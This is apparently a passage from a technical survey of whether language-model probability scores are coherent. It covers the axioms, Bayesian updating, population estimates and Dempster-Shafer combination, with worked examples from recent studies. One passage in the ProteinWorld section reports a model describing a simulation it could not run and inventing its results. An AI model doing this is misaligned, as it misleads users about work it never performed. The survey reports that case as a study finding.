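Jev's errors were also concentrated where it was least certain. The average miss was 0.142 when its score for the positive claim was between 0.3 and 0.7, but only 0.018 when the score was within 0.1 of either end. The low overall average therefore offers a designer little reassurance, because the uncertain cases are the ones where a small change in the score can change the decision.

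Unlike GPT-OSS-120B, Jev was no more coherent when it received the questions together. Its average miss was 0.064 whether Li and colleagues sent the ten questions about an item in one request or in ten separate requests. Jev may assess each question separately even within one request. If so, joint questioning helps only when each answer can depend on the others.

### Scores that pass because they are stuck

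Scores can satisfy some of the axioms without carrying any information about the claims. If a model gives every claim a score of 1.0, the score for a conjunction equals the product of the scores for its parts, and no claim scores higher than a claim it implies. Matta and colleagues found that nearly all the verbalized scores from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model were close to 1. On two-step questions, these scores missed the product rule by an average of only 0.060.

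The partition check detects such scores. If a model gives six different answers to a question over 16 attempts and rates each at 1.0, the scores sum to 6, although only one answer can be right. The sums of the Qwen model's verbalized scores differed from 1 by an average of 5.06. Sampling scores pass this check automatically because each is an answer's share of the 16 samples, and the shares always sum to 1. A designer therefore has to choose checks that the score being tested can fail.

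Overconfident scores can pass the complement check too, for instance 1 for a claim and 0 for its negation. Dragonevskiy found that a model with 7 billion parameters showed almost no incoherence but also gave near-maximal confidence on most items, and concluded that part of its apparent coherence was just overconfidence.

Sampling scores cover the whole range, so they can fail more of the checks. Matta and colleagues tested monotonicity with two-step questions such as "Where was the director of this film born?" They asked the full question 16 times and used the share of the most frequent answer as the score. They then supplied the director's name and asked only for the birthplace. The second question should be easier, but the model's score on it was lower in 31% of cases. The scores stuck near 1 were lower in 4.9% of cases.

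The 31% is weaker evidence of incoherence than it looks. Suppose the model gives a score of 0.95 to Smith being the director and nearly 1 to Smith having been born in France. It should then give France a score of about 0.95 as the director's birthplace. If the researchers then tell it that the director is actually Jones, its best answer for Jones's birthplace might deserve only 0.5. This drop violates no axiom, because the two scores concern different people's birthplaces. A correct answer to the full question guarantees a correct answer to the second step only if the model reached it through the right director. The same problem affects the product rule test, in which the sampling scores missed by 0.257 on average.

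Chance also contributes to the 31%. If the model's true rate of giving its most frequent answer is 0.8 on both questions, the share in 16 samples has a standard error of 0.1, and the second share will be lower than the first almost half the time. Some of the 31% may well be real incoherence, but a cleaner test would use only questions where the model reliably answers the first step correctly, and count only drops too large to be chance.

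### Beliefs or measurement

Matta and colleagues point out that a failed check may mean either that the model's beliefs are incoherent or that the method of getting the score distorts coherent beliefs. To distinguish these, they propose testing whether the method gives the same score under equivalent wordings. If it does and the scores still break the axioms, the beliefs must be incoherent.

By that standard, Matta and colleagues' results don't settle the matter. Their sampling scores changed by 0.163 on average when they paraphrased the question, so the method is not faithful enough for them to attribute the violations to the model's beliefs. They nonetheless describe the violations as failures of the model itself, which their test cannot establish.

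The results from Qwen3.8-27B point more toward measurement error than toward incoherent beliefs. Its token scores for a claim and its negation summed to 0.74 on average, and its verbalized scores to 1.05. Both methods used the same questions about the same items, so a single set of beliefs can't produce both sums unless at least one method distorts them. Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence is partly a property of the method. GPT-OSS-120B was nearly perfectly coherent when it saw all 14 claims at once, which is also easier to explain if asking about each claim separately causes part of the incoherence.

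Training could lead a model to give contradictory probabilities for the same claim in different prompts, even if it predicted text perfectly. Dragonevskiy proves this with two imaginary authors who write equal amounts, one always asserting a claim and the other always denying it. The first writes formally 60% of the time and the second 40%. A model that predicts their text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.6 after a formal question and 0.4 after an informal one. Both numbers are correct predictions of the text that comes next, but they contradict each other as probabilities of the claim. A trader could buy a bet on the claim at 0.4, sell it at 0.6 and keep 0.2 whether or not the claim is true. More training text of the same kind would not remove the contradiction. The proof doesn't establish how much of the incoherence in real models has this cause, and training after the text-prediction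 stage may reduce it.

Matta and colleagues reject the general argument that separate chats don't have to agree because nothing makes them the views of a single believer. A person who is asked about rain in one conversation, and about rain and cold in another, is still bound by the conjunction rule. *Revealed Rationality* accepts a limited version of the argument and recommends giving the model the same role in every question, since there is no clear reason why answers in different roles should agree.

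The dispute matters less for an aggregator than for a theory of what models believe, because a system that multiplies or adds the scores needs them to be consistent with one another, and they are inconsistent whichever explanation is right. The cause does affect what a designer should try next. If the method is at fault, a different prompt or kind of score may help, while incoherent beliefs would probably require a different model or further training.

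### How much incoherence matters

These checks can only rule scores out, because coherent scores can still be inaccurate or uninformative. In the three-label test, a system that assigned 1/3 to every single label and 2/3 to every complement would pass every check, but its scores would give no information about any item.

However, incoherent scores are less accurate than they could be. For any incoherent set of scores, some coherent set has a better Brier score whichever claims are true. Scores of 0.7 for a claim and 0.6 for its negation have an average squared error of 0.225 if the claim is true and 0.325 if it is false. Changing the scores to 0.55 and 0.45, which requires no knowledge of the subject, would reduce these errors to about 0.203 and 0.303.

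People's probability judgments are incoherent too, and in the election study they were far more incoherent than GPT-5's. Human judgments are still useful, so incoherence doesn't make a source worthless. But a method that requires coherent inputs, such as probabilistic logic, would have the same problem with those people's answers as with GPT-5's.

The best defense of current scores is that small violations of the axioms may be harmless. For GPT-OSS-120B, changing each score by about 0.002 would make a typical set coherent. This change is far smaller than the calibration errors of 0.1 or more that are common in language models, and it would hardly affect an average or a decision based on a threshold. The defense seems right for this kind of model and prompt.

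The figure of 0.002 comes from one prompt, however, and an irrelevant remark from a user can make it many times larger. Small changes also matter more near the ends of the scale, where moving a score from 0.001 to 0.003 roughly triples the odds. Errors can also accumulate over a chain of inferences. Dragonevskiy extends an older theorem in probability logic to show that the total error is at most the sum of the errors at each step, so 20 steps with an error of 0.002 each would add at most 0.04 to the uncertainty of the conclusion. That is tolerable, but an error of 0.05 per step could add as much as 1, which leaves no useful guarantee.

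A system that requests some scores and computes the rest may also never detect the contradictions. Adding Jev's scores for two of the three labels gives an average of 0.76 for "one or the other", while asking Jev directly gives 0.62. The result depends on which claims the designer chose to ask about. Li and colleagues recommend using a single multiple-choice question when exactly one option can be true, because Jev's answers to such questions always sum to 1. They also warn against mixing these scores with answers to yes/no questions, because Jev's scores for the same label differed by 0.09 on average between the two formats.

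## Whether scores respond correctly to conditions and new evidence

Coherent scores for single claims don't contain enough information for Bayesian updating. Suppose a model gives coherent scores of 0.3 to a freezing night and 0.1 to a burst pipe. The probability of a burst pipe given a freezing night could then be anything from 0 to 0.33, so someone who learns that the night was freezing can't tell from the scores whether to raise or lower the probability of a burst pipe.

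A Bayesian network needs conditional probabilities to fill this gap. The network is a diagram with arrows from each variable to those that depend on it, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. Sequential updating, which revises a probability as each piece of evidence arrives, needs likelihoods, which are the probabilities of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false. A designer who gets these numbers from a language model needs them to be consistent with one another and with the model's scores for the single claims.

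### Two equations that the numbers should satisfy

Bayes' rule is simplest in odds form:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false).

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, that a pump has a worn bearing. It puts the probability of vibration at 0.9 with a worn bearing and 0.3 without one. The likelihood ratio is 3, so if the pump vibrates, the odds of a worn bearing should rise to 3 to 4, a probability of 0.43. If the model instead gives 0.7 when asked directly about a vibrating pump, that answer implies a likelihood ratio of about 9, roughly three times the ratio from its own likelihoods.

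The law of total probability concerns the same numbers before anyone has checked for vibration:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z), summed over every possible state z.

For the pump, the probability of vibration should be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. If the model directly answers 0.25, changing the probability of a worn bearing can't make the numbers consistent, because a weighted average of 0.9 and 0.3 can't be below 0.3. We can't tell from either mismatch which number is wrong.

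Some systems also substitute one kind of probability for another. *ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses a list of relevant factors to predict which of two outcomes is more likely. Bayes' rule requires the probability of each factor given each outcome. The system instead uses a language model to estimate the probability of the first outcome given each factor. It then treats that number as the likelihood of the factor under the first outcome, and 1 minus that number as the likelihood under the second.

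This substitution gives the correct likelihood ratio if the model starts from even odds. Otherwise, the base rate is counted again with every factor. Suppose the first outcome happens 80% of the time and three factors are irrelevant to it. An accurate model gives 0.8 for each factor, and the formula multiplies the three odds of 4 to 1 together, giving 64 to 1, or a probability of 0.985 instead of 0.8. Qiu and colleagues call the substitution an approximation for symmetric priors. They average the result with that of a second network, which lets factors depend on one another, but the second network uses the same scores and can have the same error.

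### Numbers in the prompt and numbers from the model

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests whether probability estimates from seven current models obey the law of total probability. In one item, three news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. The prompt gives the accuracy of careful and careless sources and each source's track record. In separate requests, the model estimates the probability that the plant will close, the probability that one of the sources, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful, the probability of closure if the Gazette is careful, and the probability of closure if it is careless. The correct answers satisfy the law, since 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Other items replace the stated probabilities with phrases such as "usually" or "most sources are careful".

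Potash measured the gap in log-odds between the direct answer and the weighted average of the model's other answers. Near a probability of 0.5, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The table gives average gaps for four of the models. Each compound claim has several linked parts and is true only if all of them are true.

| Model | News sources, numbers stated | Compound claims, numbers stated | Compound claims, words only |
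|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.164 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.045 | 0.046 | 0.230 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.013 | 0.169 | 0.641 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.020 | 0.376 | 0.798 |

The first column is based on only five items, but the models also did very well on another type of simple item with stated numbers. The gaps grew when the models had to turn words into numbers and combine several parts. Haiku's 0.798 corresponds to a change in probability from 0.50 to about 0.69. The two best models were still consistent enough for many uses, as their gaps averaged less than two percentage points across all items.

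Some of the gap is random. Potash asked a subset of the items in three wordings to measure how much of the gap persisted across them. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26, but GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording, while much of Gemini's remained. Averaging over wordings would therefore help GLM more. The estimates of the persistent part have wide margins of error, and for GLM it could be zero.

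In every model, items with a larger gap between the direct answer and the weighted average also had larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since two numbers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth, but a designer can still treat a large gap as a warning of error without knowing any correct answers. The designer can't use it to decide which number to keep. The weighted average was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model.

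Networks for causal questions must also distinguish learning that something happened from making it happen. In an item about batteries, technicians had mostly used slow charging on batteries from one production line. DeepSeek V4-Pro gave 0.67 as the probability that a battery would keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly regardless of its line. That was the success rate among batteries the technicians had chosen to charge slowly, and the correct answer was 0.605. The model made this error even though it had answered every component question correctly. The only other such error came from GLM on the same item.

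### Whole populations and their subgroups

The same law applies to estimates for groups of people. If a model estimates that 50% of men and 60% of women support a policy, its estimate for all adults has to lie between those figures. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), a study of using models in place of survey respondents, gives a simpler example. If a model estimates that a group has 100 Black men, 102 other men and 300 men in total, its estimates are inconsistent because the first two add up to 202.

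Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, repeatedly divided populations in two, asked models for an estimate for each subgroup, and combined these into an estimate for the whole. They found widespread mismatches in current frontier models between the combined estimates and direct estimates for the whole population. With persona prompting, where the prompt describes a kind of person whose answers the model should reproduce, estimates built from finer subgroups often matched human data better than direct estimates did. This pattern, which they call the "macro fallacy", persisted when they divided the population differently. They conclude that the models have relevant information about the subgroups but don't reliably use it when estimating the total.

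This seems to conflict with Potash's result that the assembled answer was usually no better than the direct one, but differences between the tasks might explain it. Potash's models also had to infer the weights, such as the probability that the Gazette is careful, and on items with stated numbers those weights had larger errors than the conditional answers. The weights for men and women can come from a census. A designer who has reliable weights therefore has some reason to ask about subgroups and calculate the total, but much less reason if the model has to supply the weights too.

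### How far evidence moves the scores

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) compares the updates that base models make with the updates their own likelihoods imply, using models from five families with up to about 14 billion parameters. In one example, the model's probabilities for "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" after "My favourite author is" give the prior. The evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." The probability of that sentence after each name gives the likelihoods, and the probabilities of the names after the sentence give the posterior.

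The main measure was the correlation between the implied and actual changes in log-odds, calculated across 6,460 combinations of authors or other options, evidence and conversation history. It rose with model size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model. Across all the models, this measure had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of the parameter count.

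Larger base models therefore update more consistently, but a correlation doesn't measure whether the updates are the right size. A model that always moved a third as far as it should would have a correlation of 1. Imran and colleagues chose correlation because the obvious alternative, average squared error, has a different flaw. If a model gives every word the same probability, its expected and actual updates are both zero, so its error is zero too.

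The updates were generally too small. For the smallest and largest models in each family, the slope of actual against implied updates was between 0.30 and 0.48, where perfect updating gives 1. At a slope of 0.48, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1 moves a prior of 0.50 to 0.74 instead of 0.90. Even the largest Qwen model updated in the direction implied by its own likelihoods only 76% of the time.

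Some of the apparent underreaction may come from the method. Each piece of evidence is a phrase of several words, whose probability depends on style as well as meaning. Random error in the implied updates would flatten the slope even if the models responded correctly to the meaning. Imran and colleagues found the lowest slope for the least probable phrases, which fits this explanation. They tested no chat or reasoning models.

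Two other studies suggest that models make opposite errors when they update on new evidence. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, asked Llama-3.1-70B about its opponent's hand in poker. Its beliefs were slightly closer to what the cards alone implied than to what the cards and the opponent's actions together implied, so it seems to have given the actions too little weight. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), the models appear to have discarded most of their prior beliefs after seeing the first results. This second finding is less direct because another language model inferred the beliefs from written reasoning. If both findings are right, a designer can't correct every model by making its updates larger.

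The order of the questions can also affect the scores. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that two models combined evidence almost optimally in a scenario about doctors and nurses, but their reported posteriors depended substantially on the order in which the researchers asked for the numbers. A pipeline that asks for the prior first may get a different posterior from one that asks for the prior last.

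### When breaking Bayes' rule helps

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured inconsistent updating with a quantity called the information processing gap. Chen's team asked models for priors and likelihoods over four hypotheses and multiplied the two to get the posterior for comparison, according to a later paper, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal).

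The gap comes from a 1988 result by the statistician Arnold Zellner, which *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) explains. Zellner treated updating as a process with information going in, from the prior and the likelihood, and coming out. On his measure the output can never exceed the input, and only Bayes' rule loses nothing. If p is the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for each hypothesis and q is the one the model reports, the loss is

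Σ q × ln(q / p).

Suppose there are two hypotheses and Bayes' rule gives the first a probability of 0.80. Reporting 0.60 produces a gap of 0.10, and reporting 0.95 produces a gap of 0.09, so an update that is too small can have nearly the same gap as one that is too large.

Chen and colleagues tested several ways for models to update on evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation from the models' own numbers. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' priors or likelihoods are themselves wrong.

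Suppose five independent observations each favor a claim by 1.5 to 1, but a model's likelihoods put each ratio at 9 to 1. Starting from even odds, the correct probability is 0.88. Applying Bayes' rule to the model's likelihoods gives odds of 59,049 to 1. A model that ignored its own likelihoods and answered 0.90 would break Bayes' rule but be almost right. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* points out that Zellner's kind of information loss concerns agreement with the prior and likelihood, not closeness to the truth.

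This finding counts against a common reason for building Bayesian pipelines, that models combine evidence badly and software can do it correctly. If the likelihoods are too extreme, software that combines them correctly also compounds their errors. The model's own shortcut might have limited those errors.

### Exact updates with reasoning and code

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) report the most favorable evidence in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They first tested coherence on 30 scenarios built from forecasting questions, ten for each of three requirements. Two are the partition and monotonicity rules from the previous section, and the third is that equivalent descriptions of an event should get the same probability.

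When each question had its own chat, the violation rate was above 50% for almost every combination of model and requirement. When all the questions were in one chat, as in the joint prompts of the stock-return study, the rate fell to 10% (3 of 30 scenarios) for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 of 30 for Gemma 4 31B, a difference of only two scenarios. These rates don't measure how large the violations were. Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the rules of probability but don't use the same set of probabilities across chats.

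They then tested updating in two games. In a version of Twenty Questions, the model asks yes/no questions to identify an animal and scores how well each candidate fits the answers so far. These scores are compared with an exact posterior computed from the model's own likelihoods, so this game tests whether the model is consistent with itself. The other game, ProteinWorld, uses invented proteins and experiments. The prompt gives the prior and all the probability distributions, so the correct posterior does not depend on the model's own probabilities.

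Without reasoning, all five models that Filbry and colleagues tested diverged substantially from the exact posterior after a few pieces of evidence. In one small ProteinWorld example, a measurement was −1.4657. The density of that result was 0.354 for the protein Xylocorein and about 0.012 for Nebulase, a ratio of 29 to 1. The measurement practically ruled out two other proteins. The exact posterior for Xylocorein was 0.967, but Gemma 4 31B gave it 0.643. The model picked the right protein but treated the evidence as if it favored that protein by less than 2 to 1.

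Filbry and colleagues estimate that every model lost 30% or more of final success in both games. They measured success by the probability on the true answer at the end, compared with that of an ideal Bayesian agent. That agent also chose its own questions or experiments, so the loss combines poor updates with the poor choices that followed from them.

Reasoning removed much of the loss. Gemma 4 31B gave the exact value, 0.967, and matched the ideal agent throughout the simple version of ProteinWorld. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes or answers cut off by the token limit. The gain was smaller in Twenty Questions, but Gemma stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

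A harder version of ProteinWorld has no formula for the likelihoods, so the posterior has to come from simulation. The main results that Filbry and colleagues report for it come from Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are that model's answers in one example, rounded to two decimal places:

| Protein | Reference answer | Reasoning and code | Reasoning | Reasoning, with an instruction not to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
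| Chronocortin | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Glycorectin | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Luminase | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0 |

With reasoning alone, the model correctly identified the need for a simulation, but it described one it could not run and made up the results. When the prompt ruled out simulation, the model reasoned from each protein's average properties and gave two proteins a probability of exactly zero. These zeros are worse than ordinary errors in sequential updating because, under Bayes' rule, no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. With access to Python, the model wrote and ran a correct simulation, and the remaining differences from the reference answer look like sampling noise.

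### Calculating a posterior and already having one

In ProteinWorld, the prompt contains everything that determines the answer. A model that gets it right has understood the problem and done the calculation, or written code to do it. This ability includes setting up the right simulation without help, but it doesn't show that the model's scores for ordinary claims behave like a posterior. A doctor who asks whether a drug caused a rash doesn't supply the probability of a rash with and without the drug. The model has to estimate those probabilities itself, so its score can be wrong even if its arithmetic is correct.

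Twenty Questions is closer to the doctor's case, because the likelihoods come from the model. The game is probably still an easy case, since most questions about animals have nearly certain answers. In Potash's results, GPT-6.1 Sol was almost perfectly consistent on compound claims when the prompt stated the numbers, but its average gap rose to 0.164 when the prompt used only words.

An aggregator usually relies on scores that already behave like a posterior. It does the arithmetic itself, so the model's skill at calculation adds little. The model supplies the prior, the conditional probabilities and the likelihoods, and the aggregator treats them as if they all came from one distribution. But it often collects them in separate requests, and Filbry and colleagues found violations in more than half the scenarios when they used separate requests.

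The exception is a system that gives one model all the evidence in one conversation and asks for the final probability, because it relies on the model's ability to calculate. Filbry and colleagues suggest that modern reasoning models may no longer need strict frameworks that fix much of the probabilistic model from outside, because letting the language model do the whole update gave comparable results. They still recommend keeping an explicit record of the current probabilities, so that the probabilities stay coherent between conversations and people can inspect them.

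Even then, someone has to check the likelihoods against data unless the prompt supplies reliable ones. For the pump, that means finding out how often pumps with and without worn bearings vibrate. If the true rates are 0.6 and 0.4, a model that consistently uses 0.9 and 0.3 will satisfy both equations but treat vibration as twice as strong a sign of a worn bearing as it is.

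## Whether scores can serve as Dempster-Shafer belief masses

When the scores for a claim and its negation sum to less than 1, Dempster-Shafer theory can count the rest as ignorance. A source with no evidence about a question can assign all its belief to ignorance, whereas Bayes' rule needs a prior and likelihoods even when nobody knows them. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) lists several recent uses with language models, such as resolving conflicts between retrieved documents and combining the verdicts of several models that act as judges. To use the theory, a designer has to convert model outputs into belief masses, and the result depends heavily on the conversion method.

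### Mass, belief and plausibility

Suppose the question is whether a drug interacts with alcohol. A source divides a total mass of 1 among three sets of possibilities, for example by assigning 0.7 to "true", 0.1 to "false" and 0.2 to "true or false". The 0.2 represents ignorance, because "true or false" rules nothing out.

Belief in a claim is the total mass that guarantees it, here 0.7. Plausibility is the total mass consistent with it, here 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. A claim's plausibility equals 1 minus the belief in its negation. If no mass represents ignorance, belief and plausibility are equal and are ordinary probabilities.

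When a question has three possible answers, a source can also assign mass to a pair of them. *Random-Set Large Language Models* (Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) gives an example that can also be applied to a medical test, with masses of 0.4 for "positive", 0.2 for "negative" and 0.4 for "positive or inconclusive". The last 0.4 represents evidence that rules out a negative result but doesn't favor either of the other two.

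| Claim | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Negative | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 0.4 |
| Positive or inconclusive | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Belief in an impossible claim must be 0, and belief in a certain one must be 1. If two claims can't both be true, belief in "A or B" must be at least the sum of the beliefs in A and in B, whereas a probability must equal that sum. The full axioms extend this inequality to any number of overlapping claims, and together they are equivalent to requiring that no mass is negative. With three answers, the mass on a pair is the belief in the pair minus the beliefs in its two members, which gives 0.8 − 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 for "positive or inconclusive". If that subtraction gives a negative number, the scores can't be beliefs.

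The masses also need a meaning, as the 0.3 for the urn does. Denœux (2020) describes the usual canonical example, in which a truthful informant picks a code at random and sends you a message encrypted with it. You know how likely each code was, but not which one the informant used. There is a 70% chance that the code is one that decodes the message to "the drug interacts with alcohol", a 10% chance that it gives "it doesn't", and a 20% chance that it gives something uninformative. Those percentages are the masses. So a mass of 0.7 is the chance that the evidence proves the claim, rather than the chance that the claim is true.

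### Dempster's rule

Now suppose a second truthful informant sends another message, with a code chosen independently of the first. The chance that the first message means B and the second means C is then the product of their masses. If both are accurate, the truth lies in the overlap of B and C. If B and C have no overlap, that pair of codes is impossible, because truthful informants can't contradict each other. Dempster's rule therefore discards such pairs and rescales the rest:

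m(A) = Σ m₁(B) × m₂(C) / (1 − K), summed over all B and C whose overlap is A.

K is the total of the discarded products and measures the conflict between the sources.

Tammet and colleagues work through a case in which one source puts 0.8 on "true" and the rest on ignorance, while another puts 0.3 on "false" and the rest on ignorance. Multiplying the masses gives 0.56 for "true", 0.06 for "false", 0.14 for ignorance and 0.24 for the contradictory pair. Discarding the contradictory pair and dividing the other products by their sum, 0.76, gives a belief of 0.74 in the claim and a plausibility of 0.92. They also simulate a world in which each source either has decisive evidence or knows nothing, and the two are never decisive at once. The simulated frequencies match the formula.

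The derivation assumes independence when it multiplies the masses. If both informants use the same code, the second message adds nothing, but the rule still counts it as new evidence. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* replaces the products with a joint mass for each pair of sets, and Dempster's rule is the special case for independent sources. A designer using the general version has to know how the sources depend on each other.

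### One score, several readings

A language model usually gives one number, but a yes/no question requires three masses. If two models give a claim scores of 0.7 and 0.3, a designer could interpret those scores in at least three ways.

| Reading of the score | Masses for 0.7 | Masses for 0.3 | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support, with the rest as ignorance | 0.7 true, 0.3 ignorance | 0.3 true, 0.7 ignorance | 0.79 | 1.00 |
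| Probability, with the rest as "false" | 0.7 true, 0.3 false | 0.3 true, 0.7 false | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Distance from a neutral 0.5 | 0.4 true, 0.6 ignorance | 0.4 false, 0.6 ignorance | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Under the first reading, the sources never conflict, and the claim lacks support only if both are uninformative, so the belief is 1 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.79. Under the second, "true" and "false" each have a product of 0.21, which normalizes to 0.50. The third reading treats a score of 0.5 as no evidence and doubles the score's distance from 0.5 to get the belief mass. Tammet and colleagues describe this conversion for systems that score the strength of evidence.

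The first reading is risky if the scores mean something else. Under it, a second score of 0.3 raises the belief from 0.70 to 0.79, although many people would write 0.3 to express doubt. Two scores of 0.3 give a belief of 0.51, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would accept a claim that both models rated unlikely. Under the second reading, the same two scores give 0.16.

Few prompts make clear which reading the designer intends. The common request for the probability that an answer is right fits the second reading best. But that reading leaves no mass for ignorance, so Dempster's rule gives the same result as multiplying the odds from an even prior, and the designer gains nothing from Dempster-Shafer theory. A designer who wants the benefit of an ignorance term has to assume that the score includes information the model wasn't asked to give.

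### Whether the missing probability is ignorance

Asking a model to score a claim's negation as well can show which reading fits. If a score of 0.7 means support and the rest is ignorance, the negation should score close to 0, whereas if 0.7 is a probability, the negation should score 0.3. The Qwen3.8-27B results fall between the two, since its token scores for a claim and its negation summed to 0.74 on average. A belief function allows both this sum and the average sum of 0.71 for the three labels.

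However, the scores also have to satisfy the other axioms. Li and colleagues compared each score for "the label is Y or Z" with the sum of the scores for Y and for Z. Belief in the disjunction should be at least as high as that sum, but Qwen's score was 0.041 lower on average. That average understates the violations, because excesses are allowed but offset some of the shortfalls. The mean absolute difference was 0.158, so the average shortfall was about 0.10, counting cases without one as zero. In 14.5% of checks, a label also scored more than 0.05 higher than a disjunction or negation that it implies. This is impossible for a belief function, because any mass that counts toward Y also counts toward "Y or Z".

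The result also depends on the wording. Qwen's scores averaged 0.43 for "Y or Z" and 0.50 for the equivalent "not X". The separate scores for Y and Z summed to 0.48 on average, so on average the inequality holds for "not X" but fails for "Y or Z". Part of the failure may come from how Li and colleagues computed the scores. For 29.8% of the disjunctions, "yes" and "no" together had less than 0.8 of the probability, and a token score does not count the rest.

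The best evidence for the ignorance defense is that Qwen's sums were further from 1 on sentence pairs where people disagreed more. The correlation was 0.45 across 100 pairs, each labeled by 100 people. But people can disagree about the same two sentences because the question is ambiguous, not because they lack evidence. A general tendency to answer "no" would also push the sums below 1, and Qwen's scores were too low on all three kinds of question. A researcher could separate the two explanations by deleting the evidence from the prompt. If the gap between the sum and 1 represents ignorance, it should then grow to nearly 1, while a gap caused by a fixed tendency to say "no" should stay about the same. Li and colleagues did not vary the evidence, so either explanation could account for the gap.

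Jev's scores don't fit Dempster-Shafer theory as either beliefs or plausibilities. The three single-label scores summed to 1.14 on average, and beliefs in mutually exclusive answers can't sum to more than 1. Plausibilities can, but if the scores are plausibilities, the belief in X is 1 minus the score for "Y or Z". That score averaged 0.62, so the average belief in a single label would be 0.38 and the three beliefs would sum to about 1.13, which is again too high. Using the score for "not X" instead brings the sum down to an acceptable 0.98. But the belief in a pair of labels would then average 0.62, and it can't be less than the sum of the beliefs in its two members, which averages 0.65.

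### Zadeh's example

Dempster's rule can give an absurd result even when both inputs satisfy every axiom. The best-known example is from a 1984 book review by Lotfi Zadeh, which started a long debate about conflicting evidence, according to *Peeling algorithm on Zadeh's Example*. Suppose a patient has exactly one of three conditions: meningitis (A), a brain tumor (B) or concussion (C). One model assigns 0.99 to A and 0.01 to B. Another assigns 0.99 to C and 0.01 to B.

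The products are 0.9801 for meningitis with concussion, 0.0099 for meningitis with tumor, 0.0099 for tumor with concussion, and 0.0001 for tumor with tumor. The first three pairs are contradictory, so the rule discards 0.9999 of the total. It then divides the remaining 0.0001 by itself, which gives a brain tumor a belief of 1, or certainty, even though each model assigned it only 0.01.

Defenders of the rule reply that this follows from the inputs. The first model put no mass on any set of diagnoses that includes concussion, so it ruled concussion out, and the second ruled out meningitis in the same way. If both are right, only the tumor is left. Bayesian updating from an even prior gives the same answer, because it multiplies the two sets of probabilities and rescales them. But if each model moves just 0.01 from its preferred diagnosis to ignorance, the tumor falls to 0.015, meningitis and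 concussion rise to 0.49 each, and 0.005 remains as ignorance.

Others argue that the example misapplies the rule. Milan Daniel stresses that the rule needs independent and reliable sources, and two sources that contradict each other almost completely can't both be reliable. R Project's *Zadeh Example* reanalyzes the case and finds a plausibility of 0.99 for meningitis and for concussion, but only 0.019 for the tumor. Combining the sources under the weaker assumption that at least one is right gives nearly the same figures, assigns a mass of 0.9801 to the pair "meningitis or concussion", and discards no evidence.

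A third reply is to skip the division, so that the 0.9999 stays in the result as a warning of conflict. Pichon and Denœux (2010) discuss this version of the rule in *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination*. *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* rejects such defenses, arguing that the rule itself can't manage conflict and that the theory's foundations are contradictory.

The first reply seems right about the logic, but it doesn't help much with language models. The final answer depends on whether 0.01 of the mass should be assigned to ignorance, and scores that cluster on a few round numbers near 1 are too coarse to show that. A model that lists two diagnoses hasn't necessarily ruled out a third. The designer therefore has to decide how much mass to set aside for ignorance, and when the models disagree, that choice can determine the conclusion.

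Shafer's discounting, an established way to set mass aside, multiplies a source's masses by a reliability factor and adds the rest to ignorance. *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (2026) describes learning a factor for each source during training instead of relying on an analyst's estimate. It also notes that training a network through Dempster's rule is unstable when sources conflict, because the rule's derivative contains the term 1/(1 − K)². In Zadeh's example, this term is 100 million.

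### Where current systems get their masses

A system can measure ignorance by letting the model say it isn't sure. CIBER, described in *LLM-based Corroborating and Refuting Evidence Retrieval for Scientific Claim Verification* (Wang, Foulds and colleagues, 2025), does this when checking scientific claims against published papers. It asks a model whether a paper supports the claim, rephrases the question, and also asks whether the claim is false. It asks each question several times and sorts the replies into "support", "refute" and "neutral". Each category's share of the replies becomes its mass, with "neutral" treated as ignorance. CIBER reverses the answers to the negated questions and can discount them before it combines the masses from the two groups of questions with Dempster's rule.

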